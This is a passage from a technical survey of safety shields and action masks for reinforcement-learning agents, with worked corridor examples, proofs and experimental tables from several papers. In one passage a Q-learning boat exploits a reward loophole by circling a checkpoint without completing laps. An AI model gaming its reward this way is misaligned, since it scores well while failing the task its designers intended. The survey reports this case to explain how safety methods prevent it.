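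A designer could also divide the acceptable risk among the decisions. Each decision under an absolute threshold λ raises the lowest achievable risk by at most λ on average, and the fallback doesn't raise it. The probability of a violation in n decisions is therefore at most v(s₀) + nλ, where s₀ is the starting state. To keep this bound at 1% for a 100-step run from a safe start, λ would have to be 0.0001. In the windy corridor, that shield would keep the agent at A, as the ordinary shield does, even if the agent would otherwise visit B only once.

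A shield that remembers how much risk the agent has already taken can do better. An example from Heck and colleagues can be pictured as three bridges, each of which collapses with probability 0.1. The agent can bypass the first two bridges but has to cross the third. Crossing one optional bridge gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and crossing both gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If the limit for the run is 0.2, the agent may cross either optional bridge but not both. At each of them, however, the risk of crossing is 0.19, so a shield without memory and a threshold of 0.2 would allow both. (The paper's introduction gives the limit as 0.1, but its probabilities fit only the limit of 0.2 used in the worked example.)

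### Why a shield can't have both guarantees

Memory of the current run solves the bridge problem, but some cases would require information that no single run contains. An ordinary shield always enforces its rule and never changes the choices of a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee both when the rule caps the probability of a violation at a value strictly between 0 and 1.

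The proof uses a fork with two branches. Chance sends the agent left or right, and each branch has a detour that is always safe and a shortcut that always ends in the pit. The limit for the run is 0.5.

```
                     detour   -> safe
        +--> left  <
        |            shortcut -> pit
start --+
        |            detour   -> safe
        +--> right <
                     shortcut -> pit
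```

Heck and colleagues count a policy as safe if it takes the shortcut on only one side, whichever it is, so neither branch can have a probability above 0.5. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, each must be 0.5.

An agent that would take the shortcut on both sides always falls into the pit, so the shield has to stop it on at least one side. If the shield blocks the shortcut on the left, it also blocks an agent that takes the shortcut on the left but would take the detour on the right. That agent has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield has interfered with a safe policy. Blocking the shortcut on the right causes the same problem with the sides reversed.

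The shield can't distinguish these agents because it observes only one branch in each run, while the probability of a violation depends on both. For limits other than 0.5, Heck and colleagues put a random step before the fork. This step may end the run early, safely or in the pit, with probabilities chosen so that the total risk is within the limit exactly when the risk at the fork is at most 0.5.

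The difficulty disappears when the limit is 0, because a policy is then safe only if it is safe on every branch. A shield can therefore block the shortcut on the left regardless of what the agent would do on the right. A shield with access to the agent's complete policy could also avoid the problem, but the theorem concerns shields that receive only the choices made along the current run.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

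Heck and colleagues propose three kinds of shield that give up part of one guarantee. The shields differ in their assumptions about the branches that the agent doesn't visit.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the safest actions everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk in the current run:

extra risk = sum of P(k) × (risk of the choice at step k − v(s) at step k)

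P(k) is the probability of reaching step k along this path. The shield accepts a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most the limit minus v(s₀). Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

In the three-bridge example, the third bridge gives every state a minimum risk of 0.1, so the agent can add at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Crossing the first bridge adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, which the shield allows. Crossing the second as well would add another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. At the fork, the shield allows both shortcuts because each branch adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy but may allow an unsafe one.

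The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous actions on all other branches. It allows a risky choice only once the agent's earlier cautious choices guarantee that the total stays within the limit. It makes the agent bypass the first bridge and then allows it to cross the second. It would also block the plan of crossing the first bridge and bypassing the second, even though this is safe. At the fork, it blocks both shortcuts. The pessimistic shield always keeps the run within the limit, but often interferes unnecessarily.

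A saturated shield is also always safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. At the fork, one saturated shield allows the shortcut on the left and never on the right. Another does the reverse, and a third allows the shortcut on either side as long as the agent takes it with probability at most one half. None of the three is more permissive than the others, so a designer has to decide which freedom matters most.

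Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they work towards one in steps, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. Their program goes through recorded runs and checks each choice together with the history before it. It allows the choice if even the most dangerous policy that the shield would then accept stays within the risk limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up risk that a more useful one would need later.

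The program can build this shield offline from existing records or online while the agent acts. The online version blocks a new risky choice the first time it occurs and may allow it from the next episode onwards. It must not change the shield during an episode, because at the fork the shield would then accept the shortcut on whichever side the agent happened to be, and the total risk would be 1. The risk limit applies to each episode separately, so falls can still add up over a long training run.

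### What the safer shields allow

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the small slippery grid, two drone-delivery tasks on larger grids, and a battery-management problem. The table gives results for the three grids, with an agent that ignored safety and a limit of 0.2. Each entry gives the probability of a violation and the share of the agent's choices that the shield accepted. The additive threshold limits how much riskier an action may be than the safest one, and applies to each decision separately.

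| Grid | No shield | Ordinary shield | Additive threshold | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery, 15 states | 0.125, 100% | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 0.240, 100% | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone, 87,000 states | 0.912, 100% | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

The online and offline shields stayed within the limit and accepted far more choices than the ordinary shield. On the smaller drone grid, the additive threshold accepted every choice and exceeded the limit. On the larger grid, it stayed below the limit and accepted more choices than the safe shields, but confirming that it stayed below the limit required checking the result for this particular agent.

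The pessimistic shield was almost as restrictive as the ordinary one in every test. The optimistic shield gave almost no protection to an agent that chose its actions at random. On the slippery grid, it accepted all of that agent's choices, and the agent fell into the pit with a probability of about 0.73, even when the limit was 0.05. This may be because a random agent spreads its behaviour over many paths, so each path has a tiny probability and adds little to the extra-risk formula's total, even though the risk across all paths is large.

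Random behaviour is also difficult for the offline shield, because it stores complete histories and a long history rarely occurs twice. With the random agent on the smaller drone grid and a limit of 0.2, the offline shield accepted 72% of the choices, no more than the ordinary shield, while a simpler version that ignores the history accepted 81%. With the agent that ignored safety, the offline shield accepted 66% and the simpler version 24%.

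These tests used agents with fixed behaviour, so they measure how much freedom a shield leaves but not whether the extra freedom helps an agent learn. The shields also require a complete and correct model, including all probabilities, whereas an ordinary shield requires only the set of possible outcomes. Their overhead was moderate. The offline shields learned from a million steps of recorded behaviour, although in most cases 40,000 were nearly enough. With 50-step episodes, the online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, compared with more than 2,000 for the ordinary shield. Longer episodes slow it down, and with 200 steps it handled about 300 per second on the smaller drone grid.

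## Rules about the past and rules that demand progress (from 2022)

Under the corridor's bomb rule, the agent may stay at B on its first step there but not on its second. A shield separates these cases with a counter, which a program derives from the rule. A designer could also write the condition down directly, in terms of what has already happened:

stay is allowed if not (bomb and yesterday bomb)

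"Yesterday bomb" means that the agent stood on the bomb one step ago. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) builds whole masks from such conditions. The designer writes one formula for each action, and the agent may take an action only when that action's formula is true.

### Masks from the past

The formulas belong to pure-past linear temporal logic, whose operators refer to earlier steps instead of later ones:

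| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yesterday p | p was true one step ago (always false on the first step) |
| p since q | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that |
| once p | p is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| historically p | p is true now and was true at every earlier step |

In the corridor, the formula for west is "true", the formula for stay is the one above, and the formula for east is "not bomb". For an agent that starts at A, these formulas produce the same masks as the shield.

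A program can evaluate the formulas without storing the history. It keeps one yes-or-no value for each subformula and updates all of them at every step. The new value of "yesterday bomb" is the old value of "bomb", and "since" needs only one earlier value:

(p since q) now = q now, or both p now and (p since q) one step ago

On the run A, B, B, A, the values change as follows:

| Cell | bomb | yesterday bomb | May the agent stay? |
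|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| A | no | yes | yes |

Each update takes time proportional to the length of the formulas, however long the run has lasted. The stored values also give the learner the memory it needs, as the counter does for a shielded agent. With m subformulas, these values can multiply the number of states by up to 2ᵐ, though many combinations never occur. Varricchione and colleagues contrast this single exponential with the double exponential complexity of a shield.

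### What the designer has to work out

This comparison leaves out the designer's work. Alechina and Logan, who also co-wrote the masking paper, describe a shield as looking any number of steps ahead for violations that an action would make unavoidable. A past mask does not look ahead, so the designer has to anticipate the danger. The formula "not bomb" for east is correct only because the designer knows that there is ice beyond B and a pit beyond the ice. Nothing in the agent's history reveals the danger before it first steps on the ice.

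The same is true of the hot-water tank, where the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. Varricchione and colleagues give these two formulas:

open: level ≤ 93, and if the valve is closed now, it was also closed on the two previous steps

close: level ≥ 4, and if the valve is open now, it was also open on the two previous steps

The shield's program computed the 93-litre limit by solving a game. The designer of a past mask has to calculate that limit by hand, along with the 4-litre limit, which covers three seconds of outflow at 1 litre per second.

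Such formulas are easy to get wrong, and the ones for the tank seem to contain a mistake. Suppose the level is 93 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the agent opens it. A second later the level may be 95. If "open" also covers leaving the valve open, the mask now forbids it because the level is above 93. The mask also forbids closing the valve, which has been open for only one second, so the agent has no allowed action. The designer could fix this by applying the 93-litre limit only while the valve is closed and letting an open valve stay open up to 97 litres.

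This problem can't arise with a shield, because every state in its winning region has an allowed action. Varricchione and colleagues don't prove the same for past masks. They assume that the mask allows at least one action after every possible history, and leave it to the designer to ensure this.

Under this assumption, they prove that masking doesn't prevent the agent from finding the best policy that obeys the mask. The learner needs only the stored truth values in addition to its usual input, because those values alone determine which actions are allowed after any history. The theorem covers obedience to the formulas, but not whether the formulas enforce the rule the designer intended. It would still hold if the designer forgot the ice and allowed east everywhere.

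A second theorem shows that for every shield there is a past mask that allows exactly the same actions, provided the mask can read the state of the shield's model. The proof uses a past formula for each state of the safety automaton, true exactly when the history leads to that state. The formula for an action then lists all the situations in which the shield allows it. This construction starts from a finished shield, so the shield must still be computed. Varricchione and colleagues recommend past masks when the link between the rule and the actions is straightforward or no model of the environment is available, and shields when the rule restricts how the system may develop later.

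### A party and a boat race

They tested past masks in two five-by-five grid worlds. In the first, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests at a party. It must not serve alcohol to children or give anyone a second drink or a second snack. The robot can't tell children from adults and doesn't remember whom it has served, but the mask has access to both kinds of information. Its formula for serving includes conditions such as "not once served a drink".

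The baseline was a restraining bolt, an earlier method that gives the agent extra rewards for following the rule. In ten runs of 4,000 episodes each, the masked robot learned all four deliveries sooner. The robot with the restraining bolt broke the rule a median of 164.5 times.

In the second world, a boat should sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. It loses 1 point per step and gets 3 points for arriving at a checkpoint from the right direction. The reward has a loophole, because a boat that steps back off a checkpoint and onto it again earns 1 point every two steps without completing a lap. Ordinary Q-learning found the loophole and ended with as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones, a score of 0. The masked agent reached the maximum score of 100. Its formula for moving west was

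not (north or west) since (south or east)

which means that the last checkpoint it passed was the southern or the eastern one.

The boat race is an easy test of the method because the four formulas rule out every backward move. The designer had already solved most of the task, and the agent mainly had to learn to keep moving. A "since" formula is false until its second part has been true once, so at the start, before the boat has passed a checkpoint, the formulas forbid it to move in any direction unless the program makes an exception.

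### Why blocking actions can't force progress

The masked boat could still have stayed in place by steering into a wall, but the reward discouraged this. Neither masks nor ordinary shields rule out this kind of idleness. Suppose the corridor's goal is at B and the rule is *F goal*, "eventually reach the goal". An agent at A can always go to B later, so staying for one more step never makes a violation unavoidable, and a shield allows it. Yet an agent that stays at A forever violates the rule.

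The designer can set a deadline, as Wen and colleagues did with their counter, but a deadline also forbids runs that would have reached the goal later.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield that intervenes to make the agent progress, a problem that earlier work on post-shields had left "largely unaddressed". It covers all omega-regular rules, a class of rules about infinite runs that includes everything LTL can express. The shield uses strategy templates, which record where in a known map of the possible transitions the agent has to make progress. It compares the run so far with the template to check whether the agent is neglecting its task. The method applies to policies an agent has already learned.

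### Making the formula the goal of learning

A reward might get the agent to the goal when a shield can't. A common approach translates the LTL formula into an automaton with some accepting states, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. For *F goal*, the automaton stays in a waiting state until the agent reaches the goal, then moves to an accepting state and remains there. The program rewards the agent whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. An agent that stays at A earns nothing, so it has an incentive to look for the goal.

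The agent then learns to satisfy the formula, with no protection while it learns. It would be useful to know at least how long this takes. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of steps that depends only on quantities known in advance, such as the number of states and the accepted error. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, calls such objectives finitary.

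*F goal* is not finitary, and a small example shows the difficulty. An agent stands between two jammed doors, with the goal behind one of them. Each push opens the correct door with probability p, and the other door never opens. An agent that keeps pushing the correct door reaches the goal with probability 1. But if p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that the correct door will still be shut after 10,000 pushes, and in that case the learner has no evidence about which door to choose. An algorithm that promised an answer after a billion steps would still fail if p were small enough.

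A deadline of 30 pushes removes the problem. When p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with probability about 0.00003, so choosing the wrong door barely lowers the chance of success. When p is large enough to matter within 30 pushes, a learner will detect it in a reasonable number of attempts.

The theorem also excludes safety properties without a time limit. With two ledges in place of the doors, one solid and one that collapses with a tiny probability at each step, "never fall" has the same problem as "eventually reach the goal". Shields avoid this problem because the possible transitions are specified in advance.

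*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier learning algorithms that have guarantees for LTL because they are given similar knowledge about the environment. One from 2014 requires knowing which transitions have a probability above zero, which is much the same information as in an exact model for a shield. Others use the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If p is known to be at least 0.01, about 460 pushes on one door are enough for the agent in front of the doors to be 99% sure.

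Ordinary discounted rewards are PAC-learnable because later rewards count for so little. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward after 100 steps counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its full value. Yang generalises this to every computable and continuous objective. Continuous means roughly that two runs that agree for long enough get almost the same score. *F goal* is not continuous, since two runs can agree for a billion steps before only one of them reaches the goal. Designers who want a guarantee therefore have to replace the formula with a similar but learnable objective, or supply more knowledge about the environment.

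### Shields that keep the goal within reach

A shield can at least prevent the agent from ending up in a place from which it can no longer reach its goal. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, compute such shields from a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) rule has the form

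assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the agent

Each side of a GR(1) rule may contain conditions on the start, conditions on every pair of consecutive steps, and goals of the form GF p, which means that p must be true infinitely often. This restriction lets a program compute a strategy in polynomial time, rather than the doubly exponential time needed for full LTL.

The winning region now contains the states from which the agent can meet all its guarantees, including the recurring goals, as long as the environment satisfies the assumptions. The shield allows every action that stays in this region. Suppose the corridor had no bomb or pit rule, but the agent had to return to A again and again. The shield would still forbid east at B, because the agent can't come back from the ice. But it would let the agent stay at B forever. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing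 that liveness stays achievable but is "strictly not enforced".

### When an assumption fails

The main example is a pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must run on the next step. If there is methane, the pump must be off on the next step, because running it could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and that pumping for two steps in a row lowers the water.

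If high water and methane do occur together, the two guarantees contradict each other and no action satisfies both. The GR(1) rule makes no demands on the agent once an assumption is false, much as the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues lifts all restrictions in a paradise state. Georgescu and colleagues instead pause the agent and repair the rule:

1. A monitor compares every step with the assumptions and reports a violation.
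2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they permit the run so far. In the mine, it drops the assumption that methane and high water never coincide.
3. A second program checks whether the agent can still keep all its guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the second program produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The first program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the two repeat this until the agent can keep what remains.

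In the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run only if the water is high and there is no methane.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the resulting specification permits the observed run, that the agent can satisfy it, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stricter than before. The proof doesn't determine which guarantee should be weakened. A specification that had the pump run in methane whenever the water is high would meet the same conditions, and the only reason to reject it is the judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood.

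Repair can also come too late. If the corridor's designer forgot to account for the ice, the monitor reports a violation only once the agent has slid to D. If the repaired assumptions describe D correctly, they imply that the agent can't avoid the pit. The program then has to weaken the rule against entering the pit, and the agent falls in without breaking the new rule.

Recurring goals need their own assumptions. To require that high water always recedes eventually, the designer has to assume that the methane clears for two consecutive steps again and again, because otherwise the pump might never be allowed to run. The check in step 3 reveals when such an assumption is missing. Just as no shield can catch the agent idling at A, the monitor can't detect a violation of this assumption, because the methane may still clear later. The monitor can only issue a warning after a long wait.

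### The mine and the submarine

In the mine experiment, deep Q-networks (DQN) trained for 200,000 steps in an environment that respected the assumptions. The test environment did not. Rewards depended on the price of electricity, on how often the pump was switched and on the water level. The table gives averages over ten training runs for the learning agents, with the share of runs that obeyed the repaired rule:

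| Controller | Reward in training | Obeyed in training | Reward in test | Obeyed in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy from the repaired rule | −828 | 100% | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN without a shield | −883 | 0% | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with the original shield | −807 | 100% | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −807 | 100% | −765 | 100% |
| PPO with a limit on violations | −755 | 100% | −691 | 1% |

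The original shield let the agent take any action whenever the guarantees conflicted. These conflicts made up only about 1% of the test, but they led to a violation in every run because the agent ran the pump despite the methane. The adaptive shield prevented these violations and reduced reward only slightly. The fixed strategy was just as safe, but it earned much less reward because it ran the pump regardless of the price of electricity.

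PPO with a limit on violations, one of the methods that score accidents separately from the reward, obeyed the rule throughout training but broke it in nearly every test. In training, methane and high water never occurred together, so it had not learned to obey the rule when they did.

The second experiment used the submarine game Seaquest. A full tank holds 64 units of oxygen, and in training the submarine used one unit per step under water. In the test, consumption doubled once the level fell to 48. Over five training runs, the shield computed from the original rule failed in every test, because it let the submarine dive too deep to surface in time. The adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out. Its average reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the repaired rule from the start, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Two methods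 that limit violations through training, without a shield, also kept the oxygen from running out, but they earned only 20 and 22 points because they had learned to be extremely cautious.

The rule for Seaquest also contains recurring goals, one for rescuing divers at each of four depths. After the change in oxygen consumption, the repair program removed the goals for the two deepest levels. This is consistent with the new consumption rate of two units per step, at which a full tank lasts 32 steps, while a dive to the third level and back takes 34 and a dive to the deepest takes 46.

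Neither experiment measured progress towards the recurring goals. A run in the mine counted as successful if it obeyed the two safety rules for the pump, and a run in Seaquest counted as successful if the oxygen never ran out. The results therefore support the repair of safety rules, but they don't show how often a shielded agent reaches the recurring goals, which the shield only keeps possible.

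The repair in Seaquest was also fairly simple. The designers' rule already included a variable for faster oxygen consumption and the correct rate of two units per step, but it assumed that the faster rate would never begin. The program only had to delete that assumption at one oxygen level. A change the designers had not described, such as a current that pushes the submarine down, would have been a harder test.

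## When the model or the mask is missing (from 2022)

Every shield described so far requires a model written beforehand, but engineers often choose reinforcement learning because they have no such model. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) object that requiring a model sacrifices one of the main strengths of reinforcement learning, its ability to learn without one.

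Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a coarse model of whatever matters for safety is enough, and that nobody can do without one.

Suppose two corridors look the same from A and B, but C and D are ice in one and ordinary floor in the other. An agent without prior knowledge cannot tell at B which corridor it is in. If it is allowed to go east, it falls into the pit in the icy corridor, but if it is forbidden to, it never collects the coin in the harmless one. Experience from other places helps only if we assume that those places resemble this one.

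### Learning the model from accidents

Waga and colleagues let the agent go east. Their dynamic shield begins with the rule but no model, and it builds the model from the agent's own runs:

1. The program records each run as a sequence of moves and observations. Together the runs form a tree, in which every node is a history and every branch a move that the agent tried next.
2. It merges nodes that seem to have the same future, which turns the tree into a finite automaton. For this step it uses a variant of RPNI, an older algorithm that infers automata from examples.
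3. It combines the automaton with the rule, solves the safety game as usual and gives the agent a list of allowed actions.
4. It repeats the process as new runs come in.

Merging histories lets the shield predict a danger that the agent has not yet met in exactly that form. Without merging, the tree treats "east, east" and "stay, east, east" as unrelated histories, although both end at C. There are three actions at C and three at D, so the agent would have to fall nine times before the shield forbade the second "east" in the first history, and nine more times in the other. If the program merges the histories that end at A, a fall after one of them counts as a fall after all of them.

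Waga and colleagues changed the standard method in two places. RPNI merges two nodes unless the records contradict the merge. Early in training the records rule out few merges, so the algorithm treats different places as the same and the shield blocks safe moves. The new variant merges two nodes only if they share a sufficiently long sequence of moves and results. The required length is at most five steps in the experiments, and it usually shrinks as the agent's episodes get longer.

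In the other change, Waga and colleagues treat untried moves as safe, since the agent would otherwise stop exploring. An ordinary safety game would forbid these moves because the model contains no transition for them that keeps the agent safe. The change sets a minimum number of accidents. The shield can treat D as unsafe only after it has recorded a fall for each of the three actions there, so it can't forbid east at B before the third fall. Three falls is still fewer than the simple Q-learner's seven in the same corridor.

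The learned automaton is proven to match the real system eventually if the agent keeps trying all allowed actions and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. From then on, the shield prevents every violation, but nothing limits the number of accidents before that. The method also assumes that the agent's move and the environment's move together determine what happens next, so it allows for a gust of wind only if the shield can observe it.

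Waga and colleagues ran each method 30 times on each of seven tasks. On average, training with the dynamic shield had fewer bad episodes than unshielded training in every task, but the size of the reduction varied a lot. In a car-racing simulation, the shield cut the number of episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77%. In a five-by-five grid with a second robot that moved at random, the number of bad episodes fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623, or 20%.

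The final policies were mixed too. In the grid with two robots, the shielded agent had an average reward of 0.07 and was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 0.37 and 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. In another five-by-five grid, where a taxi collects passengers, the shield raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%. Shielding lengthened training runs by up to two and a half hours.

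The dynamic shield had about 70% fewer bad episodes in the racing task than safe padding, an earlier method that learns a model during training but doesn't merge similar states. Safe padding's definition of an unsafe state is too strict, because it includes any state with even one bad action. As a result, safe padding often finds no safe action, and the agent explores as if it had no shield.

### A safe set with a confidence level

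The cautious alternative is to forbid a move until the data show that it is safe. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, do this for environments whose transition probabilities have a particular form:

P(next state lies in X | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ν(X)

Here φ(s, a) is a known list of numbers, or features, that describes the state and action, and ν(X) is an unknown list of weights for the set of states X. Any finite grid world fits this form if it has a separate feature for each pair of cell and action, but then nothing the agent learns in one cell carries over to another. Useful features are shared between many states, and the designer draws on prior knowledge to choose them.

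In an environment of this form, the expected value of any function of the next state is a linear function of the features. The program can therefore estimate the probability of staying safe by regularized least squares, which pulls the estimate towards zero where there is little data. To be cautious, it subtracts a margin:

cautious estimate = least-squares estimate − β × uncertainty

The uncertainty is large where there is little data, and β depends on how much confidence the designer wants. The program works backwards over N steps to find the states from which the agent can stay inside a given set with an estimated probability of at least 1 − ε. It discards the other states and repeats this on the smaller set until the set stops changing, much as in a safety game.

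The amount of data this takes is easiest to see with separate features. Suppose the agent has gone west from B n times and always arrived safely. The cautious estimate for one step is then

n/(n + 1) − β/√(n + 1)

With β = 1, this estimate reaches 0.99 only after about 10,200 flawless attempts. The estimate is −β for an action the agent has never tried, so the shield forbids that action and the agent can never collect evidence that it is safe. The safe set can grow only if states share features, so that evidence from one state counts in others.

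The certificate means only that, from every state in the set, some policy keeps the agent in the set for the next N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The procedure has at most a 1 − η chance of certifying a set that lacks this property, where η is the chosen confidence level. When N is 1, the permitted risk can build up over a run, as it does under a per-decision threshold.

Hashimoto and colleagues need fresh data for the certificate, because a set that the program picked for looking safe in one dataset will probably look safe in that dataset again. The fresh runs can't use the current shield, since it depends on the old data. Each later shield update needs another fresh batch and adds another chance of error.

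The method also needs an existing list of safe actions for a small set of states. It can extend a designer's knowledge of what is safe, but it can't start from nothing, roughly as Alshiekh and colleagues predicted.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Without a shield, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations. With a shield, all 30 were, for both a deep Q-network and SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. The number of runs in which the car reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28 for the deep Q-network and fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA. However, the experiment used a hand-tuned margin instead of the one from the theory, so no confidence level applies to these results.

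### When the agent can't see where it is

A shield can also lack information about the current state. A delivery robot with a good map may still be unable to determine which of two identical corridors it is in. Researchers model such problems as partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives observations that only partly reveal the state.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023), the shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the agent will still have a way to continue that is safe for every state on the updated list.

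Suppose the agent in the corridor can't see its cell, and moving east from A sometimes fails. After one attempt, the agent may be on A or B. Going east again would be fine from A, but from B it would put the agent on the ice, so the shield forbids it. It allows staying once, because at worst that would be the agent's second step on the bomb. Going west leads to A from either cell, so the agent's position is then certain again.

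This shield needs no probabilities. The agent must never enter a bad state, so an unlikely position counts as much as a likely one. The designer only has to know which transitions are possible, and if the only requirement is to avoid bad states, including transitions that never happen does no harm. Carr and colleagues also want the shield to keep the goal within reach, which requires an exact list of transitions. Otherwise the only route to the goal might depend on a transition that doesn't exist.

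They prove that an agent with such a shield eventually reaches the goal if it gives every allowed action a positive probability, though there is no limit on how long this may take. The result rules out an agent that stays idle forever, which ordinary shields can't prevent.

Building the lists takes the most computation, because twenty states have about a million possible combinations. Carr and colleagues used an existing method based on logical solvers and computed each of their shields within a few minutes.

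They tested the shields on six small grid tasks. In two, an agent with unreliable movements has to get past hazards, and in two others it has to avoid moving robots. In the remaining tasks it has to catch an opponent before it escapes, or collect valuable rocks. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, for 5,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation:

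| Training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agents broke the rule in 63% of their training episodes. Shielded agents also usually learned faster. In one of the hazard tasks, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In one of the tasks with a moving robot, the unshielded learner settled in a corner where the robot couldn't reach it and got a reward of −100, when the best possible was 991.

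In the other task with moving robots, the shield made little difference to the reward. It mostly blocked actions that had a tiny chance of causing a collision, and the unshielded agent could usually take those without colliding. The goal was also hard to find. A random agent reached it in 1% of episodes without a shield and in 8% with one.

Part of the shield's advantage might come from the information in its list of possible states, so Carr and colleagues gave the same list to unshielded agents as an extra input. The list helped them learn, but less than the shield did, and they still broke the rule. When the agents could see the full state, even the unshielded ones quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, so the hidden state was the main difficulty.

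### Phasing out a shield

The last two rows of the table come from agents that trained with a shield for the first 1,000 episodes. Those that lost it abruptly had learned to rely on it. For the others, Carr and colleagues applied the shield with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so the agents gradually experienced the consequences of unsafe actions. Their 27 violations during training may be low partly because the shield was still active much of the time. The 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid danger themselves.

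After their Snake experiments, Könighofer and colleagues suspected that an agent learns more from crashes than from penalties. Gradually switching off the shield lets some crashes happen, so it is suitable only where a few violations are tolerable, for example when the shield is stricter than necessary.

### When the rule changes during the run

Sometimes the model is complete, but nobody knows in advance which safety rules will apply. For example, a robot on unfamiliar ground may detect obstacles only at close range, and each new one adds a place that it must always avoid. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) assume that the designer can list all the rules that might come up.

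With 20 possible obstacles, there are about a million combinations, too many to compute a shield for each. Computing a new shield from scratch when the robot discovers an obstacle could take too long. Corsi and colleagues compute 20 shields beforehand, one for each obstacle, and combine the relevant ones during the run. In every state, the program allows only the actions that all these shields allow. It then removes any state that has no action left, along with the actions that might lead there, and repeats this until nothing changes.

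The removal is necessary because two shields can contradict each other. For example, if the robot can't stop at a slippery junction with a hazard on each side, one shield allows only right and the other only left. Each is correct for its own hazard, but together they allow no action, so the robot has to stay away from the junction.

The combined shield is no stricter than one computed from scratch. Each separate shield is maximally permissive, so if one of them blocks an action, no policy that obeys all the rules could use it.

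The robot might already be in a bad position when a new rule arrives, such as sliding towards a pit it has only just detected. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything beyond sensor range as unsafe. The robot must always be able to stay within the area it can see, so it would never step onto ice whose far end is out of sight. It keeps the old shield until a new one covers its current position. They prove that the robot stays safe this way and always has an allowed action.

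In the simulated navigation experiments, preparation took a few minutes. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. If obstacles are stationary, the old shield remains valid during this delay, so even a fast robot loses only time. This would not hold if obstacles could move into the area that the robot has already checked.

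### Predicting the mask

Sometimes a correct mask is available only during training. A simulator contains the full state of the world, so a program can work out which actions are valid, but a physical robot has only its sensors. Zabounidis and colleagues train the policy network to predict the mask from its observations, so that it can use its predictions when the correct mask is no longer available.

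They add one small output per action to the network, which estimates the probability that the action is valid. During training the true mask still controls what the agent does, and it also supplies the correct answers for the predictor. The two objectives are simply added together:

L = L(PPO) + λ × L(validity)

In the experiments λ is 10. For each action a, let p(a) be the probability that the predictor gives to the right answer. The usual loss for such a predictor is −log p(a), averaged over all actions. But in Craftax at least 35 of the 43 actions are typically invalid, most of them obviously so, and these easy cases would dominate the average. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore use a weighted version:

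L(validity) = −(sum over a of w(a) × (1 − p(a))ᵍ × log p(a)), averaged over states

The factor (1 − p(a))ᵍ plays down the easy cases. With g = 2, an answer that the predictor gets right with a confidence of 0.99 counts about 170,000 times less than one where it is undecided at 0.5. The weight w(a) depends on how much the predicted mask would change the agent's behaviour:

w(a) = π(a) × |log π_true(a) − log π_pred(a)|

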